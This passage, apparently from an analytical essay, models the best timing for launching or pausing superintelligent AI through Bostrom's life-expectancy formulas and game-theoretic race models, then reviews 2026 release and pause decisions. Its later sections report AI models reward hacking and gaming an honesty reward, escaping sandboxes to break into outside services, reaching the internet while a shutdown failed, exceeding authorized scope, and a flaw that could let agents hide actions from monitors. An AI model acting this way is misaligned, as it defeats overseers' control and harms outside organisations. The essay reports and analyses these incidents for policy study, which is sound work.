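But a society can also launch later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and p(t) the risk of catastrophe if the launch comes after t years. The average number of years people have left is then

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

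The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. If p falls at a constant rate r, the total is greatest when the launch comes as soon as p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6 percent. A society facing a 5 percent risk should launch immediately, one facing 20 percent should wait eight months, and one facing 50 percent should wait 9.4 years. This rule is almost the same as the lab's, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of the background hazard.

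The table shows how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds other considerations, with the risk still falling by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption added | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
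| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has opposite effects in the second and third rows. If a successful launch only lengthens life, the benefit comes in distant years, which a high discount rate makes almost worthless. Starting from a 50 percent risk, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life also becomes twice as good, part of the benefit begins immediately, and an impatient society wants it sooner. The same increase then shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

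### Bostrom's pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause before deployment is then about 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

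The recommended pause lengths mostly depend on the assumed pace of safety research. In the model, this research slows down after exactly 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, and the best time to launch is usually one of those moments. If the fast phase lasted three years, the recommended pauses would be longer. Nobody has measured how quickly research on a finished superintelligent system would reduce its danger.

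Bostrom also considers how fast society should build the system. If development would normally take five more years and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to finish the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Gan's scenario favoured an early pause, partly because advanced models in that scenario are dangerous to keep. Bostrom's main version treats the finished system as harmless until launch. When he doubles the death rate during the pause to allow for a more dangerous world, the best pause with the same 20 percent starting risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

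When Bostrom added tests to a version of his model in which nobody knows the starting risk, the change in the average wait ranged from a decrease of two years to an increase of almost two years across his eight scenarios. The risk at launch remained high in some scenarios. In the one described above, it averaged 20.6 percent with tests and 22.9 percent without.

He warns that a real pause could harden into a permanent ban. In his first model, if the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is eight months and adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so a 1-in-1,000 chance that the pause never ends would cancel the gain. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait adds about 210 years and is worthwhile unless the chance of a permanent ban is above roughly 24 percent. The possibility of a permanent ban is therefore a good argument against pausing only if the danger is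 already fairly low.

### Who gets the long lives

All these results assume that success gives everyone a very long life. Bostrom also considers an alternative in which people gain only 20 years. That lowers the acceptable risk in the simple test from 97 to 33 percent. In the timing formula, with a starting risk of 20 percent, it lengthens the wait from eight months to almost 11 years.

Several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted that the treatments would reach everyone. If only one person in ten received them and the rest still had 40 years to live, the acceptable risk in the simple test would be 77 percent, or 25 percent if only one in a hundred received them. Both figures come from averaging across everyone, even though most people would be accepting the danger with no prospect of benefit.

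Bostrom also assumes that ordinary deaths continue at today's rate until the launch. If medicine lowered the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old before then, far fewer people would die during the wait. In the scenario above, starting from a 50 percent risk, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom concedes that such a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably, but one commenter objected that he never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

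The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk is falling by 10 percent a year, the timing formula implies that people with ten years left on average should immediately accept any risk below about 48 percent. People with 60 years left should wait until the risk reaches 13 percent, which takes four years from a starting risk of 20 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

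This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If a life is essentially complete at about 70, the young are worse off than the old, because they may never reach that age. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best date significantly later, but he rejects the view. He argues that life seems complete by old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is evidence that old people value their remaining time, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend it.

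### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, under the simple test, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, because it could leave no survivors to have children and rebuild. Anyone who rejects killing 97 percent and cares even slightly about the future should therefore reject the gamble.

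Bostrom replied that the simple test shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The test leaves out how the years are distributed and whether extra years matter less in a long life, so he goes on to use more complicated models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Killing 97 percent would also make the lives of survivors and victims very unequal, which some people consider bad in itself.

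The commenter answered that the objection applies to the later models too, at lower percentages, which seems right. With a discount rate of 3 percent and life twice as good after success, an immediate launch at a 20 percent risk is acceptable under the model, and killing a fifth of humanity for certain would be equally acceptable. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing explains why someone might reject the certain killing but accept the gamble. The distinction is less convincing when a developer deliberately launches a system it knows to be that dangerous.

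The problem comes from adding up deaths one at a time, which gives the last billion deaths no more weight than the first, although the last billion would also end every family, language and institution. A planner could count the end of humanity as a separate loss and still take a person-affecting perspective, since many living people want humanity to continue.

### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom's focus on well-being leaves out most of what people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that policymakers might still act on. His other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing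 about consent. Häggström considers agreement from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable requirement, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He compared his analysis to information for a patient, who still decides whether to have surgery. But a patient decides only for himself, whereas launching an AI would impose the risk on everyone, including people who refused it. The models therefore can't settle who has the right to choose, and Bostrom says they don't support any particular policy on their own.

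How strongly people care about later generations is an empirical question. In the forum discussion, one side cited climate policy and plans to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence of such concern. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to future ones. Both observations are compatible with a moderate concern for the future, which is enough to change the best release date considerably.

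One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much later the launch would come if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the launch comes after 11 years instead of eight months. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date, so giving up a little of it allows a large reduction in risk.

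### When future generations count

If everyone who might ever live counts equally, the deaths of present people during a delay are a tiny part of the total. Future generations lose very little from a 30-year delay but everything from extinction. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait then depends mainly on the background hazard again and returns to about 29 years.

Discounting can cancel most of the case for waiting. Bostrom's formula also works for civilization as a whole if the chance of extinction replaces the death rate. Suppose a successful launch would end all other threats and make life ten times as good. With no discounting, the best wait is still 29 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it falls to eight years, and at 3 percent the launch should come immediately. A planner who claims to count future generations but discounts their welfare at 3 percent therefore acts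 much like one who counts only the living.

But counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that a planner would accept a large risk for longer lives even if the social discount rate is zero. His planner chooses between deploying AI now and never deploying it, so refusing would deprive every later generation of the longer lives. If the planner could deploy it later instead, those generations would lose almost nothing. Jones's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause.

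Population growth also matters on a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Jones points out that extra people and extinction risk are measured in the same units. In his simple model, if AI raised annual population growth by 1 percentage point, it would fully offset a 1 percent annual extinction risk, and the planner would have no reason to switch the AI off. Many people would reject that exchange, because creating new people doesn't compensate those who die. They would then need a reason for objecting to extinction other than the number of people who will never be born.

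Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government can't base policy on concern for future generations, because that argument implies that society should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimates also support higher spending, and counting descendants would raise them sharply. Klement's investment newsletter article *preventing the terminator scenario* cites a figure from Jones's 2025 paper of 29.5 percent of GDP a year when children and grandchildren are counted, which few voters would accept.

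## How a rival changes the best date

So far, a single developer or planner has chosen the date. If there is a rival, a developer that waits for better evidence may lose the market and still suffer a catastrophe that the rival causes. Gan's scenario represented the rival as a fixed deadline. In the models below, the rival also chooses when to act, and its choice depends on what it expects the first developer to do.

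### Two developers and one test

Suppose two developers have each finished a model built on the same design, so either both models are dangerous or neither is. As before, the chance of danger is 8 percent, and a test that catches 75 percent of dangerous models will give its result next period. The first developer to release takes the whole market, worth 100 if the design is safe. If both release in the same period, each gets 50. If the design is dangerous and either developer releases, each loses 500. Nobody can undo a release, and next period's gains and losses count for 90 percent as much as today's.

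A developer without a rival should wait, because releasing now is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 500 = 52 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (92 − 0.02 × 500) = 73.8. The table shows the same developer's expected values when it has a rival.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the test | 32.4 | −40 |
| Release now | 52 | 6 |

Releasing now is better for each developer whatever the rival does. Both therefore release and get 6 each, although each would get 32.4 if both waited. The test is as accurate as before, but its result comes too late to prevent the loss once the rival has released.

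If the loss is above about 816, a developer that expects its rival to wait should wait too. At a loss of 1,000, each developer gets 23.4 if both wait, while one that releases alone gets only 12. But if the rival releases, a developer gets −80 by waiting and −34 by releasing. It should therefore wait only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will.

Formal work on AI races started with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reports that teams in this model are more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about their rivals' progress. It also notes that the model assumes the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the benefit of winning. Later models drop that assumption, and some let developers watch each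 other and respond.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan compares the payoffs of a leader, who releases first, and a follower. V is the value of the prize, π the probability that the release is safe, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, I the leader's cost of releasing, and S the follower's share of the prize.

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

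The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which role is better. Leading is better once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose the follower gets nothing, π is 92 percent, I is 10 and D is 500. Players then race to release once the prize exceeds 10.9, but a release has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 54.3. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 22.4 but releases anyway, because it would expect to lose 40 as the follower. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D doubles, the top rises to 97.8 and the bottom stays at 10.9.

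This holds only if the follower suffers the full loss. If the follower escaped it, the bottom of the region would also be 54.3, and the region would disappear. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive as long as the other side also holds back.

Tan describes V as moving at random, like the project value in Dixit and Pindyck's investment rule, but says this process doesn't directly drive the result. Neither threshold contains the growth rate or volatility of V, because both come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. Tan doesn't calculate the best release date or the value of the option to wait, leaving both to later research. The model therefore shows when a player would rather lead than follow, but not how much a rival brings the release forward.

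The comparison also assumes that if one player declines to lead, its rival releases a system at today's level of safety, never a later and safer one. In the two-developer example, the size of the loss matters because the chance of a dangerous release falls from 8 to 2 percent if both wait. Tan concludes that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. That follows if each player is sure the other is about to release, but it doesn't necessarily follow if both might wait.

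The loss also matters if developers disagree about who is safer. A developer might think its own release has a 92 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90 percent chance. With a loss of 500, it then expects to gain an extra 0.02 × 500 = 10 by going first. That equals its cost of releasing, so it would race for any prize above zero.

Tan suggests sharing the prize or making the leader liable. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize would raise the racing threshold to 97.8, the level at which a planner who counted both players' losses would release. A liability of 2D, or 1,000, would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe. But in the equations, the leader pays only if the release goes wrong. Under the proposal in the text, the leader would forfeit the deposit after any release without a safety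 certificate, so a deposit of 80 would be enough.

### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) investigates why a mutual slowdown might be hard to arrange. In its model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until each stops for good. Progress by whichever firm is ahead carries a step hazard of a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits, and the hazard disappears once both have stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

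If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a ceiling on how far they will go in any equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither firm can do better by changing only its own). At the ceiling, the hazard is as large as the proportional gain in profit from further progress, even if the rival has stopped. If one firm stops there, the other will too, so either can end the race. There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

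With one set of parameters that Fudenberg and Koh plot, the floor is about 1.9 units of progress and the ceiling is 3.5. Their hazard formula gives a 44 percent chance of a catastrophe by the time progress reaches the floor, and 78 percent by the time it reaches the ceiling. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that firms can coordinate on stopping and still run a high risk, because they count only their own profits.

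Delayed news makes stopping less attractive, because the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1 per year if we take the unit of time to be a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the average delay is shorter, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they can overshoot the ceiling. When news travels quickly, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

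The limit is as generous as 15 years because each firm is certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

- Below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
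- Above 17.4 percent, willing firms can still stop immediately, and there is now a limit on the chance that two of them race forever. The limit is about 71 percent when the probability is 20 percent, and 4.4 percent when it is 50 percent.

The result most relevant to policy is that better monitoring can do harm. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, each gains more from stopping first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But each also loses less by racing on until it confirms that the other has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. At a probability of 8.3 percent, a joint stop is possible if the average delay in learning of a rival's stop is longer than about 28 months. Between 28 and 7 months, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe, and below 7 months stopping first becomes worthwhile. A regulator that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore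 do harm. In this example, the problem arises only at probabilities between about 7 and 12 percent.

The ceiling also depends on firms stopping permanently and on the danger ending when they stop. If existing systems stay dangerous after that, firms respond to how fast the hazard grows rather than its level, so a severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop the race. If firms can resume, they may go past the ceiling, though the threat of resuming could also persuade them to stop earlier.

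### Slowing down together

Because a pause in development can usually be reversed, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any development speed from zero to full at every moment. A safety threshold advances at a fixed fraction of full speed, whatever the firms do. Capabilities carry a state hazard only while they are above the threshold, so the hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

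Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 60 percent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 30 percent, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up half the difference between 60 and 30, or 15 points of yearly profit growth. A firm that slows alone gives up half of 60, or 30 points. These two losses are the cutoffs for the hazard, which is assumed to be constant above the threshold.

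| Hazard above the safety threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 a year | Racing, but no permanent joint slowdown |
| 0.15 to 0.30 a year | Either racing or a joint slowdown |
| Above 0.30 a year | A joint slowdown; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.03 and 0.06, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. Threatening to race forever after any breach doesn't lower the first cutoff. In the example with slower safety progress, profit-seeking firms would therefore race at a hazard of 0.10 a year, which few other people would accept. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society.

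Firms can also start too late. With a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 40 percent a year, two equally advanced firms pause if safety can catch up within about seven months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because a long pause means giving up growth while the danger continues.

A joint slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models. Suppose a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. The firm can then secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before the rival reacts. The slowdown can hold with a lag of up to 18 months at a hazard of 0.2, but only about three months at 0.16, just above the first cutoff.

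Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. Racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short the lag is, so openness makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it. They assume that a hidden model causes no harm until the firm deploys it. If internal use is dangerous too, these figures understate the case for inspection.

### Leads, prizes and losses

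Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A pausing state is less likely to win, but has no such risk if it does. In their sharpest case, a racing state beats an equally capable pausing state 82 percent of the time.

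The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing, a safe win is worth 1, and losing control harms each state by C.

| Outcome | Equally capable states | Leader has an 88% chance if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both racing and both pausing are stable | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
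| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A large lead therefore makes the follower less willing to pause and the leader more willing. The follower has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause but a 38 percent chance if it alone races, so it will pause only if C is high. When C is high, the leader is willing to pause even if the follower races, so it doesn't need to trust the follower to pause too. A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, a joint pause between equally capable states would become stable at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

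These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the equations, when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize safely. If a joint pause instead brought neither prize nor catastrophe, equally capable states would keep to it only if C were above 5.7.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The letters, polls and institutes are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show how any government compares losing control with losing the race, as the thresholds require.

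### Why the models disagree

All of these models assume that the rivals share the catastrophe, so that assumption alone can't explain why some predict a race and others allow restraint. The table lists the other assumptions.

| Model | What a player that holds back can expect | Role of a lead | Effect of a larger loss or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival releases anyway | Going first wins most or all of the prize | None on the racing threshold |
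| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | A willing rival stops once it learns of the stop | More profit, but the rival keeps some | Earlier stopping, if stopping ends the hazard |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival may slow down too, or race | More profit; a hidden lead makes cheating attractive | A slowdown becomes easier to sustain |
| Roussel and colleagues | The rival has already made its choice | Helps the leader pause, tempts the follower to race | A joint pause becomes stable |

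The premises in the first column account for most of the disagreement between Tan and *Racing to Ruin*. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant for Tan's player, who can't prevent it by waiting, but matters for a firm that may prevent it by stopping where rivals can see. They also explain why information about rivals is harmful in the 2016 model but can help in later ones. Teams that choose only once can use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but not to reward a rival for slowing down.

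A developer choosing a date therefore needs to know not only whether a rival is close, but also whether it would notice a delay and respond. A rival can see that a release has been postponed, but can't easily tell whether training has continued during the delay.

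## Release and pause decisions of 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to flatter users excessively. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. The old version was still available, and customers lost almost nothing by going back to it. This roughly matches the case of free withdrawal in the worked example, where a developer has no reason to wait for more evidence once a release is worthwhile on average.

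The hardest decisions of 2026 concerned models that could break into computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic could switch these models off, but they couldn't undo a break-in. Several break-ins happened during testing, before any release.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took two precautions with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Before using it internally, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). In April 2026, the company then released the model only to selected organizations.

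Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes warning signs that the company had already seen during training in February. The model was reward hacking, meaning that it earned rewards without doing the task. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before this behaviour began, losing three days of training, and changed the training tasks. This resembles a correction in the patching models, which moves the system to a better state for a fixed penalty. But the saved copy may also contain faults that nobody had noticed.

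A one-day review is short, but it delays use by only a day. At the usual 8 percent probability that the model is dangerous, a review that catches one dangerous model in ten (an invented figure) would stop one model in 125. The review is therefore worthwhile if keeping a dangerous model away from staff is worth more than 125 days of internal use. A pass is weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability of danger only to 7.3 percent. Anthropic's later experience suggests that its tests have low detection rates for some faults. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

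Restricting access made the release easier to reverse, because few customers depended on Mythos and Anthropic could cut any of them off. But Anthropic could not recall a stolen copy. In early April its security team began a company-wide security effort, partly because the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most teams had done so by early summer.

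This release fits the limited test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model fairly well, but their test ends in either wider release or withdrawal. Anthropic has instead since given ordinary customers models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, and some partners Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. The restriction also applied only to deployment. Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5 by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

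### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't find out about the break-in for a week. OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets that definition if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

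OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It described this response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026).

| Work | Length of pause |
|---|---|
| Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediate stop; each workload resumed after its own check |
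| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest RL run | Until August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

These were partial pauses in development. OpenAI restarted the largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, including stronger isolation and wider monitoring. It also required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training but set no measurable threshold for it.

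Gan's model fits the reason for the pause, since safety work was continuing and the hazard ahead was large. It fits the length less well, because in his scenario a pause worth starting is also worth prolonging. Securing a set of computers is a limited job, and much of the benefit comes when it is finished. That is closer to Bostrom's model, where the best launch date is usually when a fast phase of safety work ends. Neither model includes a standard for how secure the computers must be before the job is finished.

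OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This low threshold makes sense when a pause can end as soon as staff clear the alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

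### Releasing Astra without its strongest functions

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. A model's danger in use depends on both its capabilities and whether its safeguards work, so the risk of release can fall even as the evidence of dangerous capability gets stronger. A simple threshold rule would count that evidence against release. Suppose that in early August OpenAI had put the chance of Critical capability at 50 percent and the chance that safeguards on such a model would fail at 10 percent. The combined risk would be 5 percent. If OpenAI later became certain of the capability but put the chance of safeguard failure at 2 percent, the combined risk would fall to 2 percent.

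OpenAI's evidence on the safeguards was substantial but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get past its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would still have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, such as separate classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

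OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and placed decoy targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted to access the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A perfect score, like clean sessions in a staged release, is strong evidence only against frequent failures. On September 9, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

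OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, giving different groups different functions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports. On November 5 it released a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers, and all approved customers of the same programme were due to get access over the following weeks.

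This is close to Commey's option of early access for defenders, in which the best length for a stage depends on how fast the defenders work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, along with proposed patches. Tying wider access to the share of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed would protect the defenders' head start better than a timetable in weeks.

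### The September pause and restart

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this alert, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the breach rather than 165.

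In detection models, an alarm and a stop are usually the same event. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, the controls needed only 0.05 seconds after detection, but here stopping took ten times as long as detection. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. This shortens the delay after an order, but not the time people take to decide to give one.

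OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resumed on October 1, and announced the restart on October 23. The company said it had first run security tests, made fixes, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the tests, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the few services OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging.

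After a search finds many flaws, few or many may remain. Suppose ten days of searching turned up 40 flaws. By Dalal and Mallows's formula for software, about two would remain if each flaw had a discovery rate of 0.3 a day, and about 23 if the rate were 0.1 a day. The total therefore matters less for a restart than whether discoveries had nearly stopped by the end of the search.

On October 22, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities at OpenAI that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

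OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, using stored web material instead, a change that doesn't depend on finding every flaw. This lowers exposure without stopping development, an option that the models of pausing leave out. OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't explain what those improvements would look like. Some of the exposure also moves to internal use, when OpenAI's staff can give a model wider access to the internet and to the company's own code. A fault that only the live internet provokes may therefore first appear during internal use.

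### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, names Astra as a model the company held back. No condition for reviving the release is publicly known.

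Customers already had Astra, which explains the decision better than irreversibility does, because OpenAI could have released the new model on its own servers and withdrawn it later. If a safe upgrade adds only 2 per period to what the existing model provides, instead of the 10 in the worked example, the break-even belief falls from 9.1 to about 2 percent. A developer should therefore demand more evidence of safety for a small upgrade than for the first model of its kind, even when it can withdraw both.

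The worked example also assumes that the model's danger is fixed, so a failed test settles the decision. But OpenAI can retrain GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes its decision more like Ross's choice to revise a faulty process. OpenAI should then compare the cost of retraining with the value of the upgrade.

The failure also suggests that not all safety work carries over from one model to the next. On September 1, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, citing how well it stayed within authorized scope. Within a month, Astra's successor had fallen short on the same quality. One case isn't enough to measure how much safety work carries over.

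### When the test itself causes harm

The incidents of 2026 showed that testing can expose outsiders to danger before an AI system is released, whereas models of release decisions generally treat testing as a source of evidence and release as the start of exposure. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached four other services besides Hugging Face during testing. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

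Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of its tests. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objects that the earliest incident Anthropic disclosed, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of test records.

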